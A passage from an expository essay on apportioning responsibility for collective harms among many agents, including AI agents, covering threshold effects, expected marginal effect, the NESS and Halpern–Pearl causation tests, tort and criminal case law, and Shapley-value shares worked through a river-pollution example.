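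Budolfson thinks real supply chains resemble Richard's basement. Supermarkets and wholesalers always have some unsold meat, which they sell for pet food or animal feed, and this buffer absorbs small changes in sales. He argues that even a fairly small buffer is enough if it is reliable. He adds that cattle ranchers tend to raise as many animals as they can afford, so a one-cent change in price would hardly affect the size of the herd. Similarly, he argues that if one household turns off its lights, the voltage nearby changes too little for the power company to measure.

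McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, don't dispute that buffers exist, but they deny that a shopper learns much from this. Suppose an egg producer restocks a warehouse only when it is nearly empty. The buffer then sets the size of the threshold, but the shopper still doesn't know how close the warehouse is to its next delivery. In other cases the waste is constant. A shop that always orders a thousand more chickens than it expects to sell throws many away, but its order still rises and falls with its sales.

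McMullen and Halteman reply to the point about ranchers that the whole industry can respond to a fall in price even if most producers don't. Most farms absorb the fall, but the least profitable ones are already close to leaving the business. They also estimate the size of a threshold. An average chicken grower produces 329,000 birds a year, or about 900 a day, and they suppose that the smallest adjustment a distributor can make is to delay one shipment by a day. A shopper then has roughly a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds.

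The 900 birds come from industry figures, but the 1 in 900 chance follows only if the shopper is equally likely to be at any point between two thresholds, an assumption that Budolfson rejects.

McMullen and Halteman's better argument is that a purchase differs from a vote. Votes have no further effect once the election is over. If a shopper leaves a chicken on the shelf, the shop has one more in stock and may place its next order slightly later. A contribution that misses one threshold can therefore still count toward the next. The river works the same way if the pollutant stays in the water from month to month, but not if the current carries it off.

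Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, points out that buffers move thresholds without removing them. If buffers make thresholds rarer, they usually also make the effect of crossing one bigger, and the two changes tend to cancel out. The expected effect of a purchase would be close to 0 only if the shopper had detailed evidence about where the thresholds are and how many other people will buy. Richard's customer has both kinds of evidence, but Hedden argues that not even industry experts have them for the world chicken market.

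Hedden allows for one exception, in which someone who plans the whole supply chain deliberately keeps demand far from any threshold. A customer might then know that the two are far apart without knowing the level of either. He sees little reason to expect this in a market with many independent producers, but a single company that runs a thousand AI agents on its own servers could easily plan this way.

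### Working back from a large group

Thresholds are hard to find, but the effect of a large number of contributions is often measurable. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, start from an economic estimate that for every additional million chickens people buy, farms produce only about 760,000 more, because higher prices put off some other buyers. Those purchases add an average of about 0.76 chickens each, so a single purchase can add far less than that only if some of the others add much more.

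They see no reason to expect such large differences. A million extra purchases across the United States in a week would be fewer than three per supermarket. For the differences to be that large, a shop would have to respond wildly differently to the first extra chicken than to the second or third, or its response would have to depend on sales at thousands of distant shops.

Their second argument allows the harm function to be as jagged as anyone likes. A shopper's uncertainty about total consumption smooths out the jumps. Suppose that the shopper's best guess for the year is 9.6 billion chickens, with a standard deviation of 10 million. The chance that the total falls within the likeliest band one million wide is then only 0.04. Isaacs and colleagues also assume that a million extra purchases never add more than two million birds, or 2 per purchase. They prove that the expected effect of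 one purchase is at least

0.76 − 0.04 × 2 = 0.68 chickens

They don't want readers to take this number literally. It shows that the argument works only if uncertainty about the total is wide compared with the number of contributions it takes to produce a visible change. Richard's customers don't meet this condition because they can predict his sales to within a thousand or so, while it would take about 3,000 extra sales to change what he prints.

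They also respond to the objection that a signal fades as it passes along a supply chain. Suppose that each shop sends its order changes by carrier pigeon and only one pigeon in ten arrives. This cuts the expected effect of one purchase by a factor of ten, but it cuts the effect of a million purchases by the same factor. So if a million purchases still have a large effect on production, as the evidence suggests, fading can't have removed almost all of the expected effect of one purchase.

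Whether one person's abstention from meat matters is still disputed. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* calls attempts to show that it does "unsuccessful or at best inconclusive". But Isaacs and colleagues agree with Budolfson that the expected effect doesn't have to equal the average effect, and that the answer depends on what people know. On chickens, their case looks stronger than Budolfson's because it rests on a measured response to large changes in demand.

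AI agents may often be more like Richard's customers than like supermarket shoppers. A trading agent can see many of the orders waiting in the market, and an agent with access to its operator's logs may know exactly how many others are running. As Hedden notes, better information usually lowers the expected effect of an act, except in the rare case where the agent learns it is exactly at a threshold.

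Better information doesn't lower the expected effect of a contribution when averaged over everything the agent might learn. Suppose a chicken buyer always finds out the day's exact total before buying. In 24 cases out of 25 the effect of buying is 0, and in the other it is 25 chickens, so the average is still one chicken per purchase. If the buyer decides not to buy in that one case, the information has prevented the harm. If the buyer buys anyway, an auditor who checks ten purchases has about a two in three chance of finding that none had an effect.

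A buffer is also less worrying if it would make a group's restraint pointless as well as an individual's. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosophy blog post, argues that the best reasons for thinking one person's restraint is pointless apply equally to many people's, so the verdict is the same for the individual and the group. This is plausible for the T-shirts, where even a thousand fewer sales would change nothing, but false for version (c) of the river, where three agents can save the fish by holding back together.

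### Harms with no visible trigger

These calculations all need a point at which one more contribution makes things worse. The philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that expected value can deal with every collective harm. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), her survey of the subject distinguishes an extremely small chance of making a difference from a chance of making only a very tiny difference, which may be too small for anyone to notice.

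Derek Parfit's harmless torturers are the standard example. In Kagan's version, a victim is wired to a machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. The victim feels no pain when all the switches are off and terrible pain when all are on, but each switch adds so little current that the victim can't tell whether one more is on. Nobody seems to be pivotal, wherever they come in the sequence, so everyone's expected effect seems to be 0.

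One response is to count harms that nobody can feel. Kagan thinks this may work for some harms, but he finds it hard to believe that a pain can get worse without feeling worse. He argues instead that the case as described is impossible. If the victim were asked "are you in pain?" with no switches on, the answer would be no. If each setting felt the same as the one before, the answer would still be no with all thousand switches on, but we know that it is yes by then. So at least one switch must change how the victim feels.

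The change can be small. Kagan suggests that the victim might report mild discomfort ten times out of a hundred at one setting and eleven times at the next. A researcher would need about 15,000 reports from each setting to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, so a victim who compares the two settings once could easily miss it.

According to Hedden, Nefsky objects that Kagan dismisses the sorites paradox. The paradox is that adding one grain of sand never seems to turn something into a heap, yet enough grains do make a heap. If "in pain" is vague in the same way, there may be no particular switch that takes the victim from not being in pain to being in pain.

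Hedden's own answer avoids that question by looking at how painful each setting is. If every setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, which it isn't. Two settings that we can't tell apart can still differ slightly in how painful they are, and small differences that we can't detect can add up to one that we can. Similarly, two objects can give the same thermometer reading without being exactly the same temperature. Hedden also recommends a separate argument by Zach Barnett that such cases must contain triggers.

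This seems right for any harm that comes in degrees, and it is useful for measurement. Suppose we score the victim's pain from 0 to 100. The thousand steps add up to 100, so the average step adds 0.1. This is also the expected effect of a person who has no idea how many others have flipped their switches. Rounding the scores to whole numbers doesn't change this result, because the steps still add up to 100 even though at most 100 of them change the score. Rounding matters only when the person knows how many others have acted, because the rounded score may not change at that particular step.

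Hedden accepts one gap in the argument. Some outcomes may be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equally good. There could then be a series in which no step makes things worse, although the end is worse than the beginning. He thinks the acts in most of these cases are still wrong under a suitable theory of choice, but then the verdict no longer comes from multiplying a probability by a harm.

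### Estimating the harm from one emitter

Climate change is the most familiar case of harm from very small contributions. Gesang, in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, quotes a simple method for estimating one emitter's part. Take the emitter's own emissions d, the total emissions responsible for climate change e, and the total harm that climate change will cause h. The harm from the one emitter is then

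(d/e) × h

For example, an emitter of a million tonnes produced about 0.00000042 of the carbon dioxide that people emitted from 1850 to 2019. If all those emissions caused a million deaths (a figure chosen only to show the arithmetic), the emitter's share would be 0.42 deaths, or one death for every 2.4 million tonnes.

Gesang objects that this isn't an expected-value calculation, since it leaves out the probabilities of the effects. We can partly fix this by replacing h with a probability-weighted average of the possible amounts of harm. A small chance of a very large harm, such as rapid melting of an ice sheet, could then make up much of the total.

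The result would still be an average per tonne, which equals the effect of one more tonne only if harm grows in proportion to emissions. If harm grows with the square of total emissions, the average is half the effect of one more tonne.

The figures for e and h also have to match. For example, dividing by past emissions while counting harm from future emissions would overstate the harm done by every past emitter.

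An analyst can get closer to the expected marginal effect by running a model of the climate and its damage twice, with and without an extra block of emissions, and dividing the difference in harm by the size of the block. A block of a billion tonnes causes about 0.00045°C of warming, which is large enough to show up in the results. Isaacs and colleagues use the same method for a million chickens, and it depends on the same kind of uncertainty. Nobody knows which tonne will take the water over a particular sea wall, so a small emitter has a small chance of causing an extra flood at each wall.

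### Which cases stay at zero

The expected marginal effect works well for AI agents that don't know how close they are to a threshold. For example, trading agents from many companies may not know how many others are about to sell, and fishing agents may not know how many fish are left. The score already accounts for the probability that an agent's contribution made no difference, so a high probability doesn't excuse the agent.

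Uncertainty about the threshold can give one agent's contribution an expected effect above 0, even if everyone's behaviour is certain. Suppose that all ten agents in version (c) are sure to release, but the lethal dose is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 20 kg. One agent raises the total from 18 kg to 20 kg, so there is a 1 in 10 chance that the fish would have survived without its release. If the lethal dose is instead somewhere between 14 and 16 kg, the agent's expected effect is 0.

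This calculation therefore correctly gives zero when there is a known surplus, as in versions (a) and (c) if every agent is certain that the others will release their waste. With even a little doubt, the expected effect is no longer zero, but copies of one model that can predict each other's choices may have no doubt.

Agents or their owners can also create a surplus on purpose. Budolfson notes that factory farms could breed more animals and waste more of them, so that no single customer had any effect. In the river example, suppose p is 0.9 and the owners add two plants like the other ten. One agent's chance of being pivotal falls from 0.17 to 0.016, even though the fish are more likely to die. A penalty based on expected effects would therefore be lower for each agent when it had more polluters around it.

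Kagan would accept a score of 0 for an agent that knew it couldn't affect the outcome. Parfit also considered judging the whole set of acts together, an approach that belongs to the fifth step. But anyone who thinks each of the ten agents helped kill the fish needs a test of contribution that an agent can pass even when removing it would have changed nothing.

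## Third step: test whether an agent contributed when removing it changes nothing

Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have devised several tests of contribution that all ten agents in version (c) of the river can pass, even if each was certain that the others would release their waste. These tests show only whether an agent contributed, not how much.

### Necessary to a set that suffices

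In 1965, J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is typically an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. A short circuit can't burn down a house by itself, but it can if there is flammable material next to it. The two together are sufficient for the fire, and the short circuit is a necessary part of that pair. The pair is unnecessary because an arsonist could also have burned the house down.

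In version (c), one agent's 2 kg is insufficient to kill the fish, but together with the releases of seven others it makes 16 kg, which is sufficient. The agent is necessary to that set of eight because the other seven release only 14 kg, but the set itself is unnecessary because a different eight would also have killed the fish.

The legal scholar Richard Wright turned a similar idea, which he took from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, into a test for courts. He called it NESS, for necessary element of a sufficient set. It has three steps:

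1. List the relevant things that actually happened.
2. Choose from the list a set that includes the agent's act and is sufficient for the harm.
3. Take the agent's act out of the set. If the rest is no longer sufficient, the agent contributed.

The ten agents form 45 possible sets of eight, and each agent belongs to 36 of them, so all ten pass. In version (a), each agent's 20 kg is sufficient by itself, so both pass.

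As Schaffer describes it, Mackie's own account counts an event as a cause only if it belongs to every minimally sufficient set that actually occurred, whereas NESS requires only one. A set is minimally sufficient if it is enough to produce the outcome but would not be if any member were removed. Each of the ten agents is missing from nine of the 45 sets, so none of them is a cause on Mackie's account.

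*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) implements the NESS test as a computer program. In one of its examples, producing speakers and producing medicines each complete a separate set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, so both are causes. If only the set that includes producing speakers is complete, then only producing speakers is a cause.

### Supposing that others had held back

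The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl keep the but-for test but apply it to a slightly altered situation. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains their definition, which in version (c) works roughly as follows:

1. Check that the agent released its waste and that the fish died.
2. Look for a change in what the others did that would make the agent pivotal. If two of them had held back, the fish would have died with this agent's release (16 kg) and lived without it (14 kg).
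3. Check that the fish still die from the agent's release if only some of those changes are made. If one of the two holds back, the total is 18 kg, and if neither does, it is 20 kg.
4. Remove anything superfluous from the description of the cause. If the agent released its waste and also wrote a log entry, only the release counts.

All ten agents pass. (The number of others that have to hold back, here two, is what the degree of responsibility in the next step uses.)

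The third check rules out contributions that never had any effect. In an example Halpern discusses, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. If B had shot and C hadn't, the prisoner's death would have depended on A. But if C had held back and B still hadn't shot, the prisoner would have lived even with B's gun loaded, so A isn't a cause. For the same reason, an agent that drafts a sell order nobody executes didn't contribute to a crash.

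Halpern later tightened the definition further. In the modified version, the analyst may change only the candidate cause and hold other facts at their actual values. In version (c), changing one agent's release leaves 18 kg, changing two leaves 16 kg, and changing three leaves 14 kg, which saves the fish. A cause is therefore a set of three agents, and each agent is only part of a cause. There are 120 such sets, and each agent belongs to 36.

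One reason for the change is how the older definitions handle voting. If 17 people vote for candidate A and 2 for candidate B, the older definitions count only the 17 as causes of A's victory. But if there is a third candidate, C, who gets no votes, they also count B's two supporters as causes, because if eight of A's voters had chosen C, one of B's supporters could have produced a tie by switching to C. The modified definition doesn't allow that supposition about A's voters.

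It also distinguishes version (b), where each agent is a cause on its own, from version (a), where only the pair is. But being part of a cause can mean very little. In another of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. The antidote is part of a cause of the man's survival, although there was no poison to counteract. For such cases, Halpern suggests also considering which alternatives are normal.

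The next table compares the tests. In its last row, an eleventh agent releases 10 grams, and each release counts as a single unit.

| Agent being tested | But-for test | NESS | Halpern–Pearl | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) one of two, 20 kg each | no | yes, alone | yes, if the other holds back | part of a cause (the pair) |
| (b) one of two, 10 kg each | yes | yes, with the other | yes | a cause on its own |
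| (c) one of ten, 2 kg each | no | yes, with seven others | yes, if two others hold back | part of a cause (any three) |
| (c) plus an agent with 10 g | no | no | no | no |

If "part of a cause" counts as a yes, the last three columns agree in every row. The agreement extends beyond the river example. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of NESS is equivalent to the Halpern–Pearl test, and all of Halpern and Pearl's examples meet those conditions. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) finds six ways to make the NESS idea precise, one of which is the modified definition. For a simple threshold harm, an analyst can therefore use whichever test is easiest to explain. The choice matters more when some agents' contributions arrive too late or act only as backups.

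### Waste that arrives too late

In a case of preemption, the second plant releases 20 kg of waste after the first plant's waste has killed every fish. Someone applying NESS carelessly would count the second plant as a contributor, because 20 kg would have been sufficient to kill the fish.

Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, reject NESS for this reason. In their example, Bill's rock breaks a window and Ben's rock then flies through the empty frame. They say that Ben passes the NESS test, but that calling him a contributor is implausible.

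Halpern raises a similar problem. Claire poisons Pamela's tea, but David shoots and kills Pamela before the poison works. Wright answers that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that drinking the poison is sufficient for her death, in the ordinary sense, whether or not she was still alive at that moment. He thinks the underlying problem is that Wright never defined "sufficient".

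Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, applies the test to one causal step at a time and requires an unbroken chain of steps from a contributor to the outcome. The late plant's waste would have to reach living fish before it could kill them, but none were left, so the chain breaks at the first step. This answers Barry and Øverland's objection as long as the analyst's model includes the intermediate steps.

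The same method handles backups, which are common in computing. Suppose a second agent releases its waste only if the first fails to. If the first agent releases its waste, its but-for effect is 0 because the backup would have acted otherwise, but the first agent still passes the NESS test.

However, if the first agent holds back and the backup acts, NESS counts the first agent as a cause too, because holding back led the backup to release its waste, which killed the fish. Beckers calls this kind of result unacceptable. He adds a condition that, roughly, the agent's alternative must not lead to the same outcome by the same route or a shortcut along it. Here the first agent's alternative was to release waste, which would have killed the fish directly, so it no longer counts as a cause. A penalty based on NESS needs a condition like this, or it could punish agents for holding back.

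### Evidence of an actual process

To apply these tests, an investigator has to know which chains were complete, and the production account of causation shows what evidence to look for. For the river, this could be when each valve opened, how fast the current was, and traces in the dead fish that match one plant's waste. For a market crash, time-stamped trading records show which sales came before the price reached its lowest point.

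An agent's behaviour alone may not show whether it contributed. Halpern describes a firing squad of ten marksmen in which only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. All ten aim and fire in the same way, but only the marksman with the live bullet is a cause of the death.

Timing can also change the answer in version (c). Suppose the agents release their waste an hour apart and the fish die as soon as the total reaches 15 kg. The eighth release kills them, so the ninth and tenth agents didn't contribute, even though all ten did the same thing. If all ten release their waste at once and the pollutant mixes evenly, all ten contributed. Barry and Øverland would count three quarters of each agent's waste as killing the fish and the rest as redundant, because 15 of the 20 kg were enough.

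Halpern shows how evidence about the process can turn part of a cause into a cause. In his example, lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough to start a forest fire. In the simplest model, only the two together are a cause under the modified definition. A more detailed model can record whether the fire started from the lightning alone, the match alone or both. The analyst can then hold fixed the fact that neither acted alone, and each becomes a cause by itself. Halpern considers this an advantage, because someone who includes the mechanism in the model presumably cares about it. But two honest investigators with different models can therefore reach different verdicts.

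Some cases remain disputed even when everyone agrees on the facts. *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System* (Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025) classifies the standard types of overdetermination for AI systems that represent the world as states and actions. In one case, a collapsed bridge blocks a boat's way down a river, and a second collapsed bridge blocks the river a little further on. The paper places this case under "trumping", which it describes as the least clearly defined type.

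A search for physical traces can also miss an agent that blocks an alarm. The NESS test can still count that agent as a contributor, because the alarm's failure to sound may be a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the deaths.

### Each agent, or only the group?

An agent can pass one of these tests without everyone agreeing that it is itself a cause. On the collectivist view, only the overdetermining events taken together are a cause. Schaffer lists Mackie and Lewis among its supporters and says that their general theories, not their intuitions, led them to it. He offers four arguments for the opposing view, that each event is a cause:

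- **Its role.** Besides supporting predictions and blame, each rock's flight explains the broken window, and a harder throw would have broken it more violently.
- **A complete process.** An unbroken process runs from each rock to the window. A collectivist can reply that causes normally also make a difference to whether the effect occurs. Schaffer answers that this rule already fails for a cause with a backup, whereas the presence of a complete process still identifies the right cause.
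- **Where the group's power comes from.** If neither rock causes anything by itself, it is a mystery how the two together break the window. If each causes part of the breakage, it is hard to deny that each is a cause of it.
- **The effect of wording.** People tend to blame the whole group when they hear about "one firing squad" and each individual when they hear about "nine riflemen". Schaffer thinks the first description simply makes the group the topic of conversation.

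These arguments are stronger for version (a) than for version (c). If we know only that one agent released 2 kg, we can't predict that any fish will die. There is also nothing mysterious about a collectivist's claim that 16 kg of pollutant can kill fish and 2 kg can't. The case for calling each of the ten agents a cause therefore depends mostly on the second argument, that each agent's pollutant was part of what poisoned the fish.

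Collectivism also creates a practical difficulty. Schaffer quotes Honoré's point that unless the agents acted in concert, the law has to establish the responsibility of each one independently. Learning that all ten plants together killed the fish doesn't help a court much if the plants have ten different owners.

### Two fires and a drug death

American courts faced this problem in cases about fires that merged. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul and Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), there was evidence that a fire started by a railway engine had joined with other fires before Anderson's property burned. The railway argued that it should not be liable if another fire of innocent or unknown origin would have destroyed the property anyway. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected that argument and approved a jury instruction that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial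 element in causing the damage.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, normally requires but-for causation. Section 27 covers version (a) with an exception for multiple sufficient causes. If several acts occur and each would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others, each counts as a factual cause.

The commentary on section 27 extends the rule to sets of acts, as NESS does. In its example, three people independently lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls off. None of them could have moved it alone, but any two could have. All three are factual causes, and by the same reasoning so are all ten agents in version (c).

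The US Supreme Court took a narrower approach to a criminal statute in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Marcus Burrage sold heroin to Joshua Banka, who died after taking it with several other drugs. Experts said the heroin had contributed to his death but couldn't say whether he would have lived without it. The statute set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the use of the drug.

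The Court held that these words require but-for causation, at least when the drug was not enough by itself to cause the death. It rejected a looser test of contribution, partly because that test leaves unclear how large a contribution must be. Nothing suggested that the heroin alone would have killed Banka, so the Court didn't decide whether but-for causation is also required when the drug alone would have been enough.

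Under the *Burrage* rule, version (a) would remain an open question, but none of the agents in version (c) would be responsible for the deaths, because their releases were neither but-for causes nor sufficient alone. The Restatement would reach the opposite result on version (c). The difference is easier to accept because the Restatement's rule decides who compensates a victim, while the *Burrage* rule can add decades to a prison sentence. A rule that says only that an AI agent must not "cause" harm leaves the choice between these two tests to whoever interprets it.

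### A cupful in a flood

The main objection to tests of contribution is that they count too many agents as contributors. If every agent whose waste was in the river helped to kill the fish, then so did someone who rinsed a paintbrush in it.

In the table, the agent that released 10 grams fails all the tests. Seven of the 2 kg releases plus its 10 grams come to 14.01 kg, which isn't lethal, and eight of them are lethal without it. But this result depends on treating each 2 kg release as indivisible. If the analyst can count part of a release, then 14.995 kg of the other agents' waste isn't lethal alone but is lethal with 10 grams more. Any agent would then pass, however little it added.

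A ban on dividing releases gives erratic results. To pass, the eleventh agent needs to release at least 1 kg if the lethal dose is 15 kg, 2 kg if it is 14 kg, and only 10 grams if it is 14.01 kg.

The ban can also exclude large contributors. Halpern takes an example from Wright in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, while 14 are enough to cause injury. Only the larger discharge is sufficient alone, so the smaller one fails the test if neither can be divided. It passes if the first defendant could have discharged, say, only 4 units. Halpern thinks the model should depend on whether the first defendant had an on–off switch or could control the amount, but it is odd for the second defendant's responsibility to depend on the first's equipment.

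*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) objects to exclusions of this kind. In its example, Bob dies, and Jane is not even part of the cause under either NESS or Halpern's modified definition, because every sufficient set has to include Julie. The paper suggests looking instead for factors that make a "causal contribution". That would include the 13 units, but it would also include the paintbrush unless there is a separate cut-off.

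One of several possible cut-offs is section 36 of the Restatement, which excuses an actor whose negligence made only a trivial contribution to a set of causes that counts under section 27. It doesn't excuse a small act that was a but-for cause, such as adding the last cupful that takes the water over a wall. The section gives no figure for what is trivial, so a court has to judge each case.

Schaffer's cut-off depends on the process. A dog barking near a murder has some tiny physical effect on the victim, but it is not a cause, because the killing would have happened by the same process without it. This test works well for the paintbrush, but its result is less clear for one agent's 2 kg, since the fish would have died in much the same way from the other 18 kg.

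A fixed percentage is easier to apply but fails for large groups. Suppose a thousand agents each release 20 grams, or 20 kg in total, and the rule excuses anyone responsible for less than 1 percent. The rule then excuses every agent, although together they released more than enough to kill the fish.

A better rule for large groups might compare an agent with the other contributors, for example by excusing one that released less than a tenth of the typical amount. This would excuse an agent that released 10 grams when the others released 2 kg each, but none of the thousand equal agents. In a large enough group, an owner could still escape responsibility by dividing one plant's release into tiny amounts among many agents, so the rule also has to specify who counts as a single contributor.

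### The chance of belonging to the set

Investigators often can't tell who contributed until after the harm, but an agent has to decide before then whether to act. Barry and Øverland therefore propose a reason to refrain that depends on probability. They imagine Robinson, who lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and 50 other people shovel garden waste into the lake until the water covers the island and Robinson drowns. Forty loads would have been enough, and Tom knows that his load won't make a difference.

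They propose that Tom's reason not to shovel depends on how bad the outcome is and on the probability that he will belong to the set that actually brings it about. If people act one after another, only the first 40 contribute, so if the order is unknown, Tom's probability is 40/51, or about 78 percent. In version (c) the probability would be 8/10, whereas an agent's expected marginal effect is 0 if all the others are certain to release.

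This measure also shrinks as more polluters join, falling from 0.8 with ten agents to 0.4 with 20. It doesn't shrink if everyone acts at once, because Barry and Øverland's own analysis then counts all 51 people as contributors, which would make Tom's probability 1.

Barry and Øverland think this reason is weaker than the reason not to cause a death that would otherwise not occur. If Robinson would die anyway, Tom may shovel his waste into the lake when that is the only way to save someone else, but not just to help a friend tidy her garden. If Robinson would otherwise live, Tom may not do it even to save someone else. If nobody can tell afterwards whose waste flooded the island, Barry and Øverland would normally have everyone who shovelled pay an equal share of the compensation, because they all wrongly risked contributing.

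Barry and Øverland describe the harm in detail to justify the claim that all 51 contributed. Robinson would have drowned without Tom's load, but not at exactly the same moment or in the same way. Schaffer's barking dog example shows the risk of this approach, because a sufficiently detailed description makes almost everything nearby a cause of the death. Barry and Øverland avoid this by also requiring an intact physical process from the act to the harm, but a cupful of waste meets that requirement too.

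*Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) argues that Barry and Øverland's proposal gives the wrong reason for refraining. Suppose, in Kagan's example of the butcher and his crates of 25, that 67 people each buy a chicken, and each knows the total and their own place in the queue. On Barry and Øverland's view, the first 50 have a reason not to buy, but the last 17 don't. Yet many people think there is always something wrong with buying factory-farmed meat, even if the buyer knows it won't contribute to any more suffering.

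This objection is more serious for a moral theory than for a measurement. If an agent releases its waste after every fish is dead, it is correct to report that the agent didn't contribute to the deaths. An operator who still wants to penalize the agent can do so for breaking a rule against dumping.

The reply's second objection is that the benefits of acting too easily outweigh a small probability of belonging to the set. The third is that it isn't clear why belonging to the set is wrong. On a counterfactual view, Tom doesn't harm Robinson, who drowns either way. Tom may change the details of the drowning, but in large cases such changes can be too small to matter. The reply's example is Mary, who drives a fuel-hungry car through the desert for fun. Even if her emissions slightly worsen a drought, the effect is spread over countless people, each only imperceptibly thirstier.

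The third objection is weaker for the river, where each agent supplied a tenth of the pollutant that killed the fish, and much stronger for one of a million agents. Barry and Øverland doubt that the number of contributors matters, at least when each is necessary and knows it. Each of those contributors could have saved Robinson by acting alone, but no agent in version (c) could have saved the fish that way, so there is more reason to ask how large each agent's part was.

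## Fourth step: divide one harm among many agents

All ten agents in version (c) helped to kill the fish, although removing any one of them would have saved none. Suppose the fish were worth €1 million to a fishing cooperative, and the agents' owners have to pay for them. Four rules could set each owner's part:

- The but-for effect is the harm that would not have occurred without this agent.
- The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the fewest other agents that would have had to act differently for this agent to become pivotal. It is 0 if the agent wasn't a cause at all.
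- The Shapley share is the harm the agent adds when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which the agents could be added.
- The proportional share is the agent's quantity divided by the total quantity.

| Rule | (a) two agents, 20 kg each | (b) two agents, 10 kg each | (c) ten agents, 2 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for effect | 0 each, 0 in all | 1 each, 2 in all | 0 each, 0 in all |
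| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each, 1 in all | 1 each, 2 in all | 1/3 each, 3.3 in all |
| Shapley share | 1/2 each, 1 in all | 1/2 each, 1 in all | 1/10 each, 1 in all |
| Proportional share | 1/2 each, 1 in all | 1/2 each, 1 in all | 1/10 each, 1 in all |

In version (c), one agent's 2 kg would have decided the outcome only if two other agents had held back, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/3. If each owner paid that fraction of the damage, the cooperative would collect €3.3 million for €1 million worth of fish, because degrees of responsibility rate each agent separately and need not add up to 1.

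Chockler and Halpern introduced the measure in *Responsibility and Blame* with an election. If Mr. B beats Mr. G by 11 votes to 0, one voter's choice becomes decisive only after five others switch to Mr. G, so each of the 11 voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his six voters has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to about 1.8 in the first election and 6 in the second, though each election had one winner.

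The grade measures how close an agent came to deciding the outcome, and Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. A regulator can use its reciprocal to find the minimum number of agents, including this one, that must hold back together to save the fish. For a degree of 1/3, that number is three. But the grade doesn't always reflect how many agents shared in the harm. The voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have a degree of 1.

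### Averaging over every order

The Shapley calculation for version (c) starts with a clean river and adds the agents one at a time. In every order, the eighth agent raises the total from 14 kg to 16 kg and so adds the whole harm. Each agent is eighth in a tenth of the possible orders, so its share is 1/10. For ten identical agents the share is always H(10)/10, so all six harm functions in the first step's table give each agent 10 of the 100 units.

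The Shapley share of 0.1 equals the expected marginal effect calculated in the second step for an agent that considered every number of other releases equally likely. The two match because a random order is equally likely to put any number of agents, from zero to nine, ahead of this one. The share equals that expected effect even if all nine other agents were in fact certain to act.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule has all four of these properties:

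1. Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole harm.
2. Symmetry: two agents that would add the same amount to any group of others get equal shares.
3. Null player: an agent that would add nothing to any group gets 0.
4. Additivity: if the analyst adds two harms together, an agent's share of the sum is the sum of its two shares.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, equates the fourth property, additivity, with indifference to who acted first, and suspects that it will be the most controversial. Strictly, the two are different, because additivity is about separate harms, whereas the analyst has already left out the order by describing the harm only by which agents took part.

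Order indifference is doubtful for harms that happen in sequence. If the ten agents release their waste an hour apart, the last two come too late to contribute, but they still get 1/10 each. One of Sempere's own examples has the same problem. Ten people each replicate and publish GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld, and the first publication does all the damage, 10 million units. Each person's but-for effect is 0 and each Shapley share is 1 million, even if the other nine published too late to contribute.

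An analyst can avoid this by applying the third step first. That removes the two latecomers from the river, and the remaining eight agents get 1/8 each.

Ignoring the order in which those eight acted is an advantage, because agents could otherwise time their actions to change their share of credit or blame. Sempere imagines Alice, who waits until Bob has donated to a project that needs both of them and then claims all the credit. A polluter would instead hurry to be among the first seven, so that the eighth took all the blame.

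The null-player property can also assign a polluter no share of the harm. In Halpern's example, two companies dump 100 kg and 60 kg of a pollutant, and the lethal dose for the fish is 80 kg. The smaller polluter adds nothing when it comes first, because 60 kg kills no fish, and nothing when it comes second, because the fish are already dead. Its Shapley share and its but-for effect are therefore both 0, although it supplied 37.5 percent of the pollutant.

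### Three plants of different sizes

Shapley and proportional shares agree in all three versions of the river because the agents in each version are identical. In a new version (d), plant A releases 20 kg, plants B and C release 10 kg each, and the lethal dose is still 15 kg.

| Order in which the plants are added | Running total | Plant that crosses 15 kg |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20, 30, 40 kg | A |
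| A, C, B | 20, 30, 40 kg | A |
| B, A, C | 10, 30, 40 kg | A |
| C, A, B | 10, 30, 40 kg | A |
| B, C, A | 10, 20, 40 kg | C |
| C, B, A | 10, 20, 40 kg | B |

A's Shapley share is 4/6, or 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. The proportional shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Each plant has a but-for effect of 0 and a degree of responsibility of 1/2, since it becomes pivotal if one particular other plant holds back.

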